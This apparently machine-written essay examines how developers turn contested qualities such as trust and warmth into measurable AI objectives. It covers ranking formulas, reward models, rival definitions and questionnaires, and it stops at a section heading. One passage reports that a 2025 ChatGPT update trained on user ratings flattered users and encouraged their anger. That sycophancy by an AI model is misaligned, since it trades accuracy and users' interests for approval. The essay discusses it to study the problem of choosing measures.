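# Specifying and measuring contested social qualities, such as trust and affect, in AI objectives

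## What it takes to make a social quality an objective

Social qualities such as trust, warmth, fairness and civility concern how people regard and treat one another, and how they regard the institutions and machines they deal with. Many AI developers want their products to have or encourage these qualities. They might want a chatbot that users can trust, or a social media feed that does not make supporters of rival parties dislike each other more. Trust is, roughly, a person's willingness to depend on another party or on a system. Affect is feeling, broadly defined, including warmth or coldness towards others. Engineers can train a system only on something they have recorded, so a developer who wants trust or warmth needs a number to represent it, but even people who use these words competently disagree about what they mean.

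### Objectives in a feed and in a chatbot

An objective is the quantity that developers train or program a system to increase. The simplest case is a feed ranker, the software that decides which posts a person sees first on a service such as Instagram or X. For each candidate post, machine-learned models estimate how likely this viewer is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The ranker multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the formula for Instagram's main feed, leaving aside some terms that the live version multiplies together:

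score of post c = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + w₃p₃(c) + …

Each p is a predicted reaction and each w is its weight.

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published the weights its ranking algorithm gave to each kind of predicted engagement. No major platform had done so before, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). A like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* To use invented probabilities, a post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 1% of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.34, counted in retweets. A second post with a 30% chance of a like, 4% of a retweet and 0.2% of a reply would score 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.054 = 0.244. The first post would rank higher, although the viewer is three times as likely to like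 the second. X has since replaced that ranker, but the code it released in January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

Companies use the word "objective" more broadly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, separates four levels. The top level is company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users. The second is the metrics a team uses to judge six to twelve months of work, and the third is the metrics it uses to decide whether to launch a new feature after a week or two of testing. The lowest level is the ranking formula, which is the objective in the strict sense because it is what the software itself increases. The levels are connected. At Instagram, for example, Meta uses live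 experiments to tune the formula's weights against a few top-level metrics.

Developers use a chatbot's objective to train the model, not to sort a list of posts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The company takes a model already trained on general data, trains it further on examples of good responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them using several reward signals, which are scores for a system's outputs in training. It then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals address questions such as whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, as each prediction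 does in a feed.

Some of those scores can come from a rule or a test, as when a program checks a sum. Nobody has a test of that kind for warmth or helpfulness, and people cannot read every response that a model writes in training. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score people would give an output. The usual method, which Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, summarise, begins with comparisons: people see two outputs, A and B, and pick the better one. The reward model gives each output a number r, and the method treats the chance that a person prefers A as depending only on the difference:

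P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model predicts an even chance of a person choosing either output when both have the same r, and about an 88% chance of them choosing the one with the higher r when it leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The main model then learns to maximize its average r, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

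### Why clicks and ratings come first

A late-stage ranker at Instagram orders a few hundred candidate posts for each request, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every response it uses. An instruction to favour whatever builds trust has no effect on either system until somebody turns it into a score for each post or response. An annual survey showing that users trust a platform slightly less than last year would be informative, but an engineer could not use it to decide which of two posts to put first.

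Clicks, likes and viewing time meet the requirement with almost no extra effort, because ordinary use produces them. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024) observe in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* that they are the most abundant form of data platforms have. They also serve the business. In experiments that Facebook and Instagram ran in 2020, users with a roughly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months than users with the normal ranked feed. The normal feed's ranking included many terms besides predicted engagement, so clicks do not account for the whole difference. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath a reply.

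Asking people directly is much slower. Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company where Li and colleagues work, attaches the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" to about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click, which leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) explains that frequent questionnaires on a live-streaming service tire users, who then become less willing to respond and give less useful answers. The service therefore shows each questionnaire only with a small probability. It still collected about 10,400 responses a day, but that is very little for a system that must score everything.

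Because survey answers are scarce, platforms train a model to predict what people would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys. One of them reported that such models' predictions typically have a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though it had done better in some cases. Surveys have the advantage that a platform can send them to a random sample of users, whereas a small share of users usually produces most of the clicks.

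### Constructs and proxies

Satisfaction, trust and warmth are constructs, qualities that people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. The term comes from the social sciences, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought it into the study of computer systems. The paper's introductory example is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, which researchers infer from income, wealth, education and occupation. The simplest approach is to use income alone as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality researchers want to measure.

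Every proxy relies on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state and test them before anyone uses the numbers. Equating status with income, for example, assumes that a retired landowner with a small pension has lower status than a well-paid apprentice. Income itself can also be measured wrongly. The British benefits system once measured each claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month period. A claimant paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned two salaries in one month, and would then lose benefits.

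The same gap appears in feeds. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a survey that asked Facebook users how well particular videos matched their interests, and compares the answers with the rules of thumb Meta had been using to guess. When the old rules marked a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised the figure to 63.2%, so more than a third of its positive guesses were still wrong. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking. Much of the prediction thus reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

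A label can hide the gap between a social quality and what is actually measured. For example, Facebook has used a "broad trust" score that measures the diversity of the people who engage with an item. Diverse engagement may well be a useful sign of trust, but the score's name is not evidence that it is.

### Contested concepts

Better evidence can show that a proxy is poor only if people know what it is a proxy for. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that people will always dispute what some concepts mean. He called these concepts essentially contested, and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. Two people can settle whether a picture is in oils by examining the paint, but they may agree on every fact about the canvas and still disagree about whether it is a work of art.

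On Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to judge the value of something with several parts, and they give the parts different weights. They start from a common example, so they are arguing with one another and not merely using one word for two things. Each side has respectable reasons for its use of the concept and knows that others reject that use. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has pointed out that "essentially" refers to where the disagreement lies, which is at the core of the concept and not just at its borderline cases. It does not mean that the disagreement is fierce.

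Critics reply that calling a concept "contested" is an excuse for giving up an argument, and that a dispute is hardly a contest if nobody can ever win it. The criticism has some force against the claim that agreement is impossible in principle. But a developer needs only the weaker claim that competent speakers now dispute the concept's proper meaning, and that no fact the developer could collect before release would settle the dispute. A concept that meets these conditions is contested for the purpose of measurement, and no measure of it is neutral.

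Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, drew a related distinction between a concept and a conception. A father who tells his children to treat others fairly appeals to the concept of fairness and leaves them to work out what it requires in cases he never considered. If he tells them to divide everything equally, he gives them one conception of fairness. Anyone who writes a ranking formula also lays down a conception, whether or not they notice. A developer who asks raters which of two replies is warmer does something in between, because each rater applies their own conception of warmth and the reward model blends them.

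Jacobs and Wallach argue that much of the long debate over rival mathematical definitions of fairness in algorithms is about what fairness is, and hence about values, although it looks like a technical dispute over formulas. They add that the mathematical form makes it harder for people outside the field to join in, including those whom the systems affect most. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) reports that in 2020 engineers on Facebook's News Feed were told to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to speak only of user preferences. The paper attributes such caution by platforms to a fear of taking sides on delicate political matters. Changing the vocabulary did not make the ranking neutral, because the formula still put some sources above others.

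### Unobservable, subjective or contested

Calling all these qualities "subjective" groups together separate difficulties, and what helps with one may be useless for another.

Trust can be unobservable even after everyone has agreed on a definition. A nurse who follows the dose that a system recommends may be willing to depend on the system, or she may be obeying a hospital rule, and her clicks look the same either way. Asking her, or watching what she does when the rule does not apply, would provide better evidence.

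Affect is subjective in that it depends on the experience of the person concerned. Jia and colleagues measure hostility between parties with a feeling thermometer, a survey question about how warmly someone feels towards a group. If one voter gives the opposing party 20 degrees out of 100 and her neighbour gives it 70, they do not contradict each other. An outsider may suspect that an answer was careless or dishonest, but does not know better than the voters how they feel. Platforms face the same problem with harassment. Many have classifiers that detect it as outside labellers define it, but Cunningham and colleagues note that these can miss the experience of being harassed, which depends on things like who the sender is and what else is going on in the recipient's life. For subjective qualities, the remedy is to survey enough of the people concerned.

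Neither remedy works for contested qualities. Suppose a company wants its feed to favour sources that deserve trust. One person judges a newspaper by its record of accuracy, another by its independence from owners and governments, and a third by whether it stands up for people like her. They could agree on every fact about the newspaper and still rank it differently. A survey would help by showing how many people hold each view, but the company would still have to choose among the views or find a fair procedure for combining them.

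One quality can raise all of these difficulties. When people rate their warmth towards a political party on a feeling thermometer, they are describing a subjective state that nobody else can see. People also disagree about whether a feed should try to raise these ratings, since some citizens regard coldness towards a party as a proper response to its conduct.

### The dilemma

A developer who avoids the problem by leaving trust and affect out of the objective risks building a system that sacrifices them to whatever the objective does include. A ranker that adds up predicted clicks and replies does not penalize a post for getting replies by making people despise their opponents, and Jia and colleagues cite research in which engagement and hostility between parties rise together. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 compared the reach of posts with users' ratings of whether the posts were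 good or bad for the world. Among the posts with the very highest reach, "good" ratings were less common than average and "bad" ratings were more common.

Pursuing engagement tends to sacrifice quality, but not always. Many participants in the platform workshop reported negative relations between the two, though not everywhere, and some published comparisons suggest the opposite. In the 2020 experiments, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70% larger in chronological feeds than in ranked feeds on Facebook, and 20% larger on Instagram. However, the ranked feeds also included terms for quality, so the result may show the effect of removing those terms. Improving quality can also serve a company's own aims over time. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had passed its old level within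 three months.

The alternative is to include the quality, with the risk that the system may raise its score on a poor measure without improving the quality itself, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. OpenAI met both risks in one update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Among other changes, the company added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a natural proxy for whether a reply had served the user well. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check (a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest). OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the measures it did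 have, including a trial with a small number of users, looked good. This was OpenAI's early assessment of several changes made at once, so it cannot show how much the ratings contributed on their own. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

To make a social quality an objective, developers have to define it, build and test a measure of it, combine the judgements of people who disagree, and put the result into the objective. They then have to check whether the system has learned to score well on the measure without achieving the quality itself. Developers can instead leave the quality to human judgement, as courts and employers often do, rather than reduce it to a number, but this also has drawbacks.

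## Deciding what trust or affect is to mean

A team that wants users to trust its chatbot commits to one meaning of "trust" as soon as it starts drafting survey questions or counting how often users accept an answer. Social scientists have measured disputed concepts such as democracy and media bias for decades, and measurement theory gives them a way to separate choosing what a concept means from building a measure of it.

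### From a word to a number

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out one such scheme in 2001. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for evaluating AI. The scheme has four levels, which the table illustrates with an invented example.

| Level | What it contains | Example: trust in a chatbot |
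|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Faith in its honesty, readiness to follow its advice, feeling at ease with it |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Willingness to act on its medical answers without checking them elsewhere |
| Instrument | The procedure that produces the numbers | A question after each medical answer, with rules for scoring and averaging |
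| Measurements | The numbers | An average of 3.8 out of 5 in March |

Getting to the second level takes more work than the table shows. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring how much a model's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeans people. The researchers might choose to look at women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a published definition that mentions dehumanizing or offensive associations. Nobody can count those associations yet, so the researchers list linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and define a variable for the number of times each pattern occurs in an output. The sum of these variables is the amount of demeaning text. The researchers then decide who will do the counting (linguists, members of the groups or paid online workers) and write the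 guidelines.

Keeping the levels separate makes it easier to see what an objection is about. Someone with a disability might point out that the list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which calls for a new definition. If an auditor finds a bug that leaves one pattern out of the sum, the code needs to be fixed. In practice, a team also moves back and forth between levels, for instance when a definition proves impractical to apply.

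### What happens without a definition

Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, offer only a general definition of a stereotype and relied on online workers' judgements. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a group is a stereotype, and their answers may have contradicted each other. A similar choice can go unnoticed when it is written as a number in the code. Researchers who measure how much training data a model repeats word for word have to decide whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough, or whether it takes 50. Their decision affects disputes over privacy and copyright.

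For a chatbot, the hidden choice might be a single line:

trust = answers accepted ÷ answers shown

Under this formula, a user who catches a mistake and rejects the answer lowers the chatbot's trust score, even if a reviewer has confirmed that the division is correct and the log is complete. Somebody has decided that catching mistakes counts against trust, and a person who does not read code cannot notice this or object to it.

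Wallach and colleagues also answer six objections they have heard in conversation. The first is that current evaluations work well enough and everyone uses them. They reply that this was tolerable only while fewer real decisions depended on the systems. They say that people who already think about their assumptions should find it quick to write them down, and may discover some they had missed. To teams that already check a measure against labelled data, they reply that this tests only one narrow kind of validity. To people who say that evaluating AI is not social science, they answer that these systems do human tasks among people, so measuring them is a new kind of social science. They say a team with no time or budget for social scientists can still use the four levels on its own, but they advise against this when the stakes are high. They accept the last objection, that changing the field's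 habits will take a lot of work, and add that computing has gained before from separating what a system does from how engineers build it.

The case for writing the definition down is strong, because doing so takes little effort and exposes choices that would otherwise stay hidden. It is less certain to lead to better systems. Wallach and colleagues argue from examples, and they caution that better measurements will not inevitably improve how people develop or regulate AI.

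### Rival definitions of trust

The two papers that researchers cite most often for a definition of trust, according to *Trust Us*, define it differently. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control that party. On this definition, an employee who cooperates with a colleague only because their manager would punish any betrayal does not trust the colleague, since she risks little. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, his staff can predict what he will do, but they are unwilling to make themselves vulnerable by telling him.

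Mayer and colleagues were concerned with relations between people at work, and they restrict their definition to trust in a party that the truster sees as acting of its own will. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, needed a definition that also covered autopilots and factory controllers. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust the autopilot and intend to use it, but fly by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

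*Trust Us* connects the two definitions by proposing that a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and so forms trust as an intention. The difference matters when writing an objective. Suppose a user has one opinion of a chatbot, but would follow its recipe for soup and not its advice on a drug dose. The user's attitude is the same in both cases, so only a measure of intention would differ between them.

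Reliance is different again, because it is something people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited teaching staff with more expertise than AI but relied more on the AI, partly because of social barriers to asking staff for help. This evidence cannot establish how common the pattern is, but it shows that a count of uses may rise while trust stays low.

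Lee and See argue for calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do, because people can trust automation too much or too little. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system failed. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter condition from the same tradition, under which the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A user who believes everything any machine tells him does not meet this condition, even if the machine he is using is trustworthy.

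Some researchers also divide trust into a cognitive part, based on judgements of skill and reliability, and an affective part, based on feeling and perceived goodwill. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, found that earlier studies disagreed about how to divide them, with one counting benevolence and integrity as affective trust and another counting them as cognitive. In their own survey, with usable data from 151 participants, the two parts had a correlation of 0.78, which suggests that people do not separate them sharply. A developer who measures trust with a single score might therefore raise it by giving the chatbot a kinder tone, without making its answers more accurate.

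The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, thinks trust is the wrong thing to aim for. Other people give or withhold it, and it benefits them only when they place it well. Misplaced trust mainly benefits swindlers, and she cites the investors who handed billions to Bernard Madoff. Polls don't help much, because they measure people's attitudes towards a group rather than how truthful the group is. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. In another talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she proposes aiming for more trustworthiness instead.

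O'Neill's argument is persuasive against training a system to raise users' trust directly, but it does not make measurement easier. She concedes that trustworthiness is much harder to establish than trust, because the untrustworthy have to hide what they are. People also disagree about what makes a party deserve trust, so a developer who adopts her aim must still define a contested concept. Trust itself still matters, since the paper-mill operators gained nothing from controllers that they would not use.

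In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) doubt that a trust score is useful in practice. If one design averages 5 on a seven-point scale and another averages 6, nobody can say what the extra point is worth. The same score for a self-driving car may concern the risk of a delay or the risk of a death. Among other things, they suggest studying what makes trust possible, such as whether an explanation is useful to its reader.

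### One hundred answers

A hypothetical example shows how much the definition matters. A chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct. Its developer tests two interfaces, A and B, and records what users do with each answer.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 79 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 14 |
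| **All answers accepted** | **95** | **80** |
| **Correct decisions to accept or reject** | **83** | **88** |

A scores higher, 95 to 80, if the objective is reliance, but B scores higher, 88 to 83, if it is calibrated trust measured by correct decisions. A's users make only 3 more correct decisions than the 80 they would make by accepting every suggestion without checking. *Engaging with AI* (2025) measures over-reliance by how often users follow wrong suggestions, which is 80% of the time for A and 30% for B. In the paper's experiment, displaying the AI's confidence helped users to follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, so an interface like B is plausible.

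Strictly, correct decisions measure appropriate reliance and not the user's attitude, which could differ. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that researchers largely measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in the same way, although the concepts differ.

Calibration should be judged by whether people can tell the good answers from the bad, not by the overall rate of acceptance. Version B's users accept 80 answers, the same number the chatbot gets right. But users who accepted 80 answers at random would, on average, accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and make only 68 correct decisions. Lee and See use the related term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

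Counting correct decisions also involves a value judgement, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer is k times as costly as rejecting a right one. The total costs are then:

A: 16k + 1  
B: 6k + 6

B does less harm whenever k is greater than 0.5. For drug doses, k is surely far above that. For a mechanic looking for the cause of a fault, dismissing the true cause might do more than twice as much harm as briefly following a false lead, in which case A would be better. The acceptance log does not contain k, so somebody has to choose it.

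The two versions tie if trustworthiness means accuracy alone, since each is right 80 times, but B is ahead if it includes making weak answers easy to spot. Reliance is easier to measure than any of these alternatives because the software logs it automatically, while measuring the others requires someone who knows which answers were right.

### Rival definitions of affect

Psychologists describe feelings in more than one way. In 1980 James Russell proposed mapping them on two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Anger and fear lie close together on this map because both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Others, including Paul Ekman, describe discrete emotions such as anger, fear, disgust and joy, each with its own typical causes and effects.

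A feed's developer might get different results from the two descriptions. Suppose a new ranking formula shows users fewer posts that make them angry and more that frighten them. Measured valence and arousal could stay almost the same, while measured anger would fall sharply. An objective that rewards pleasant valence would penalize news of a disaster or a friend's post about a death in the family, although few people would want their feed to hide either.

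Warmth towards a group is different from mood, since a person can be in an excellent mood and still despise the other party's voters. Researchers often measure warmth with the feeling thermometer, as Jia and colleagues did, and one common definition of affective polarization is the difference between a person's ratings of the two sides. If a voter gives her own party 80 degrees and the other party 30, the gap is 50. It shrinks to 35 if she warms to her opponents and rates them 45, but also if she sours on her own party and rates it 65. A developer who wants people to be less hostile to each other would probably welcome only the first change, and should define the quality as warmth towards opponents. Even then, people asked to rate "the other party" may think of its leaders rather than its voters.

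The developer also has to say whose affect counts, and when. A chatbot may be called "warm" because it writes in a friendly way, because its users feel better after a conversation, or because they treat other people more warmly a month later.

### Choices that more data cannot settle

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that disputes about what a quality such as safety means come from vagueness, and that vagueness has different sources. They start with the old puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes the grains one at a time.

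One philosophical view, epistemicism, holds that a term such as "trust" has an exact boundary that people do not know. An engineer who thinks of values this way will collect more information, typically by learning people's preferences from their behaviour. Semantic indeterminism holds that communities of speakers set the boundary, and that different communities set it in different places. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with the many mathematical definitions of fairness, and with developers who use them to seek equitable outcomes. Ontic incomparabilism holds that nothing in the world favours one boundary over another. The corresponding belief in ethics is that no single scheme can rank all human values, and people who hold it tend to defend the right to refuse a system altogether.

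Dobbe and colleagues consider each response incomplete. Preference learning works badly where people's behaviour is hard or intrusive to observe. Refusal does not by itself produce a fairer alternative. Formal definitions of fairness often leave the other difficulties to someone else.

These philosophical views apply only loosely to engineering, because philosophers offer them as competing explanations of vagueness in general, whereas a developer needs to sort particular disagreements. The sorting is still useful because it shows what would help settle each disagreement. If the missing fact is how many wrong answers users accept, more data will supply it. If an engineer uses "trust" for acceptance and a psychologist uses it for an attitude, they need to agree on their terms. Disagreement over the value of k in the example is a conflict of priorities, which neither more data nor clearer definitions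 will resolve.

Dobbe and colleagues apply an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang to such conflicts. Two options are "on a par" when they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better, nor are they exactly equal. Choosing between them is hard, and requires the chooser to decide what to stand for.

A reward model cannot represent this disagreement among raters. Suppose half the raters prefer reply A because it is frank, and half prefer reply B because it is gentle. A model trained on those choices will give A and B the same score, just as it would if every rater had found them equally good and tossed a coin. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of that tie more precise.

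An earlier version of the paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020), discusses a dispute over whether Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, was safe. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs. It produced false matches, and 40% of the members it wrongly matched were people of colour, a disproportionate share. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommends for such uses and had not explained how it put the photographs together. More testing could deal with the complaint about the photographs and give error rates at every threshold, but it could not decide which meaning of "safe" to use. Amazon meant that the product works when customers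 follow its instructions, while the ACLU meant that the public is protected from what customers might actually do.

### Must a developer choose anyway?

An engineer might reply that this changes nothing, because a feed can't run until every weight in its formula has a number, and a team that waits for philosophers to agree will never release anything.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Dobbe and colleagues accept its premise, writing that every AI system requires a consensus definition of what would make it safe. They propose that developers settle in advance only the questions that would prevent the system from working if left open, and leave the rest to the people who use the system or have to live with it. In the chatbot example, the developer has to decide what counts as accepting an answer, or the software cannot record anything. But the developer does not have to fix k for everyone,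 so a hospital and a garage could each set how strongly the chatbot warns about doubtful answers.

A weakness of this division is that someone must first decide what "working" means. A company that defines success as daily use will not think 16 accepted errors prevent success. Dobbe and colleagues also give no rule for when discussion should end, and the qualities they ask of developers, such as solidarity and stewardship, are hard to check.

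Even so, the need for some definition does not justify using the first one an engineer writes. A team can write down its definition, give its reasons and say when it will reconsider, without delaying the release by much. The reply also assumes that the system will be built. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep open the option of not building it if people still object after a proper discussion.

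### Who can take part

A written definition lets more people join the argument. Wallach and colleagues mention policymakers, users, open-source developers and members of marginalized communities, few of whom could identify a value judgement built into a classifier. Anyone can read a definition of trust such as "willingness to act on its medical answers without checking them elsewhere" and ask why a health service would want to encourage that. Specialists are still needed for other questions, such as whether a questionnaire matches the definition.

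A company can follow the four levels without consulting anybody, so people may be able to read a definition without having had a say in it. Dobbe and colleagues therefore ask for channels through which people can object before and after release. They use two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit is the ability to leave a system without suffering for it, and voice is the ability to press for changes from within. Voice matters more where exit is difficult, as it now is on large social media platforms. They acknowledge that including more groups makes the choice more legitimate but a workable decision harder to reach. They also report concerns that organizations adopt participation as a form of accountability while emptying it of substance. Because a few companies control much of AI development, Dobbe and colleagues doubt that high-stakes systems will be safe without democratic oversight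 that has real power.

Some of the people with the most at stake never use the system. If a doctor accepts one of version A's 16 wrong answers, the patient bears the consequences, but the acceptance log records only the doctor's click.

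## Choosing and building a measuring instrument

A developer who has defined trust in a medical chatbot as users' willingness to act on its answers without checking them elsewhere still needs a way to measure it. The developer could send users a questionnaire, count how often they look up an answer elsewhere, show them a short question after each reply, film their faces, or pay people to read the transcripts. These instruments record different things, so the same conversation can score high on one and low on another.

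### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust in AI. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject use them. The most popular questionnaire, usually called the Trust in Automation Scale, was published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000. They looked for clusters among words linked to trust in machines and wrote 12 statements based on those clusters. Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Users rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

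McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, subtract each unfavourable rating from 8, so that a high number always means trust, and then average the 12 ratings. Suppose a user's seven favourable ratings add up to 34 and her unfavourable ones are 2, 1, 3, 4 and 2. The unfavourable ratings become 6, 7, 5, 4 and 6, which add up to 28, so her score is (34 + 28) / 12, or about 5.2.

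Twelve statements are too many to repeat in the middle of a task, so McGrath and colleagues also made a version with three. They used answers from 540 people who had each read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. They looked for the statements that agreed best with the rest of the scale and best predicted whether people said they would use the system. One is "I can trust the AI assistant", and the others concern its reliability and the user's confidence in it. The score is again the average.

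None of the three items mentions integrity or deception. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that users judge AI mainly on performance, but it also reflects their decision to select items that predict intended use. That pushes the scale towards measuring trust as an intention. A developer whose definition of trust includes honesty would do better to keep the long version.

Shang and colleagues' scale for cognitive and affective trust uses 27 pairs of opposite adjectives. Users place the AI somewhere between the two adjectives in each pair, such as "unreliable" and "reliable" or "apathetic" and "empathetic". Eighteen pairs measure cognitive trust and nine measure affective trust, and each group has its own average. Shang and colleagues took 56 adjectives from five earlier models of trust, reduced them to 33 pairs, and then dropped six that did not belong clearly to one group. One of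 the six was "malicious–benevolent", although their account of affective trust centres on perceived goodwill. Grouping items this way shows which ones people answer similarly, but somebody still has to check whether the remaining items cover the definition.

The same answers can also produce different scores. Some researchers average all 12 items of the Trust in Automation Scale into one number, after reversing the scores on the unfavourable items. Others average the favourable and unfavourable items separately, as trust and distrust. A user who finds a chatbot useful but is also suspicious of it might answer 6 out of 7 to every statement. Her combined score would be 4.3, close to the 4.0 of an indifferent user who answers 4 throughout. With separate scores, she would get 6 for both trust and distrust, and the indifferent user would get 4 for both. Scharowski and colleagues report that only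 6% of papers on human–AI interaction measure distrust.

More than half of publications also change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) adapted several scales to ask about decisions made with AI. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer a scale's items consistently, was only 0.11 for two items about understanding the decision process, compared with at least 0.74 for the study's other scales. Ashoori and Weisz left understanding out of their analysis.

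Questionnaires cost little; McGrath and colleagues paid participants £1.10 each. But they depend on people knowing their own attitudes, understanding the words in the same way and answering with care. Shang and colleagues excluded 49 of the 200 people in their first survey, for reasons such as giving uniform ratings. Self-ratings are also a poor substitute for a test of skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which people rated their own knowledge of AI and also took a test, and found a correlation of only 0.055 between the two. All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure is rough. Even so, a developer who wants calibrated trust should test whether users can spot wrong answers rather than ask them whether they think they can.

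### The trust game

Economists often prefer to watch what people do when money is at stake. In the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, two strangers each start with $10. The sender passes on any amount s, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns any amount r. They end with:

sender: 10 − s + r  
receiver: 10 + 3s − r

If the sender passes on the full $10 and the receiver returns half of the resulting $30, the sender ends with $15 and the receiver with $25. But the receiver is free to return nothing, so a sender who expects selfishness should keep the money. The amount sent therefore shows how much the sender will risk on the receiver's choice, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust. In the original experiment, 30 of the 32 senders passed on some money. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66.

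Generosity also affects the amount people send. The economist James Cox found in 2004 that people send money even when the receiver cannot return any. A cautious person, meanwhile, might send little to anyone. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers have also used the game with machines, often after participants have spent time working with the system. This adds another difficulty, because a machine has no use for money and players have to guess what its programmers told it to do.

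### Acceptance, checking and return visits

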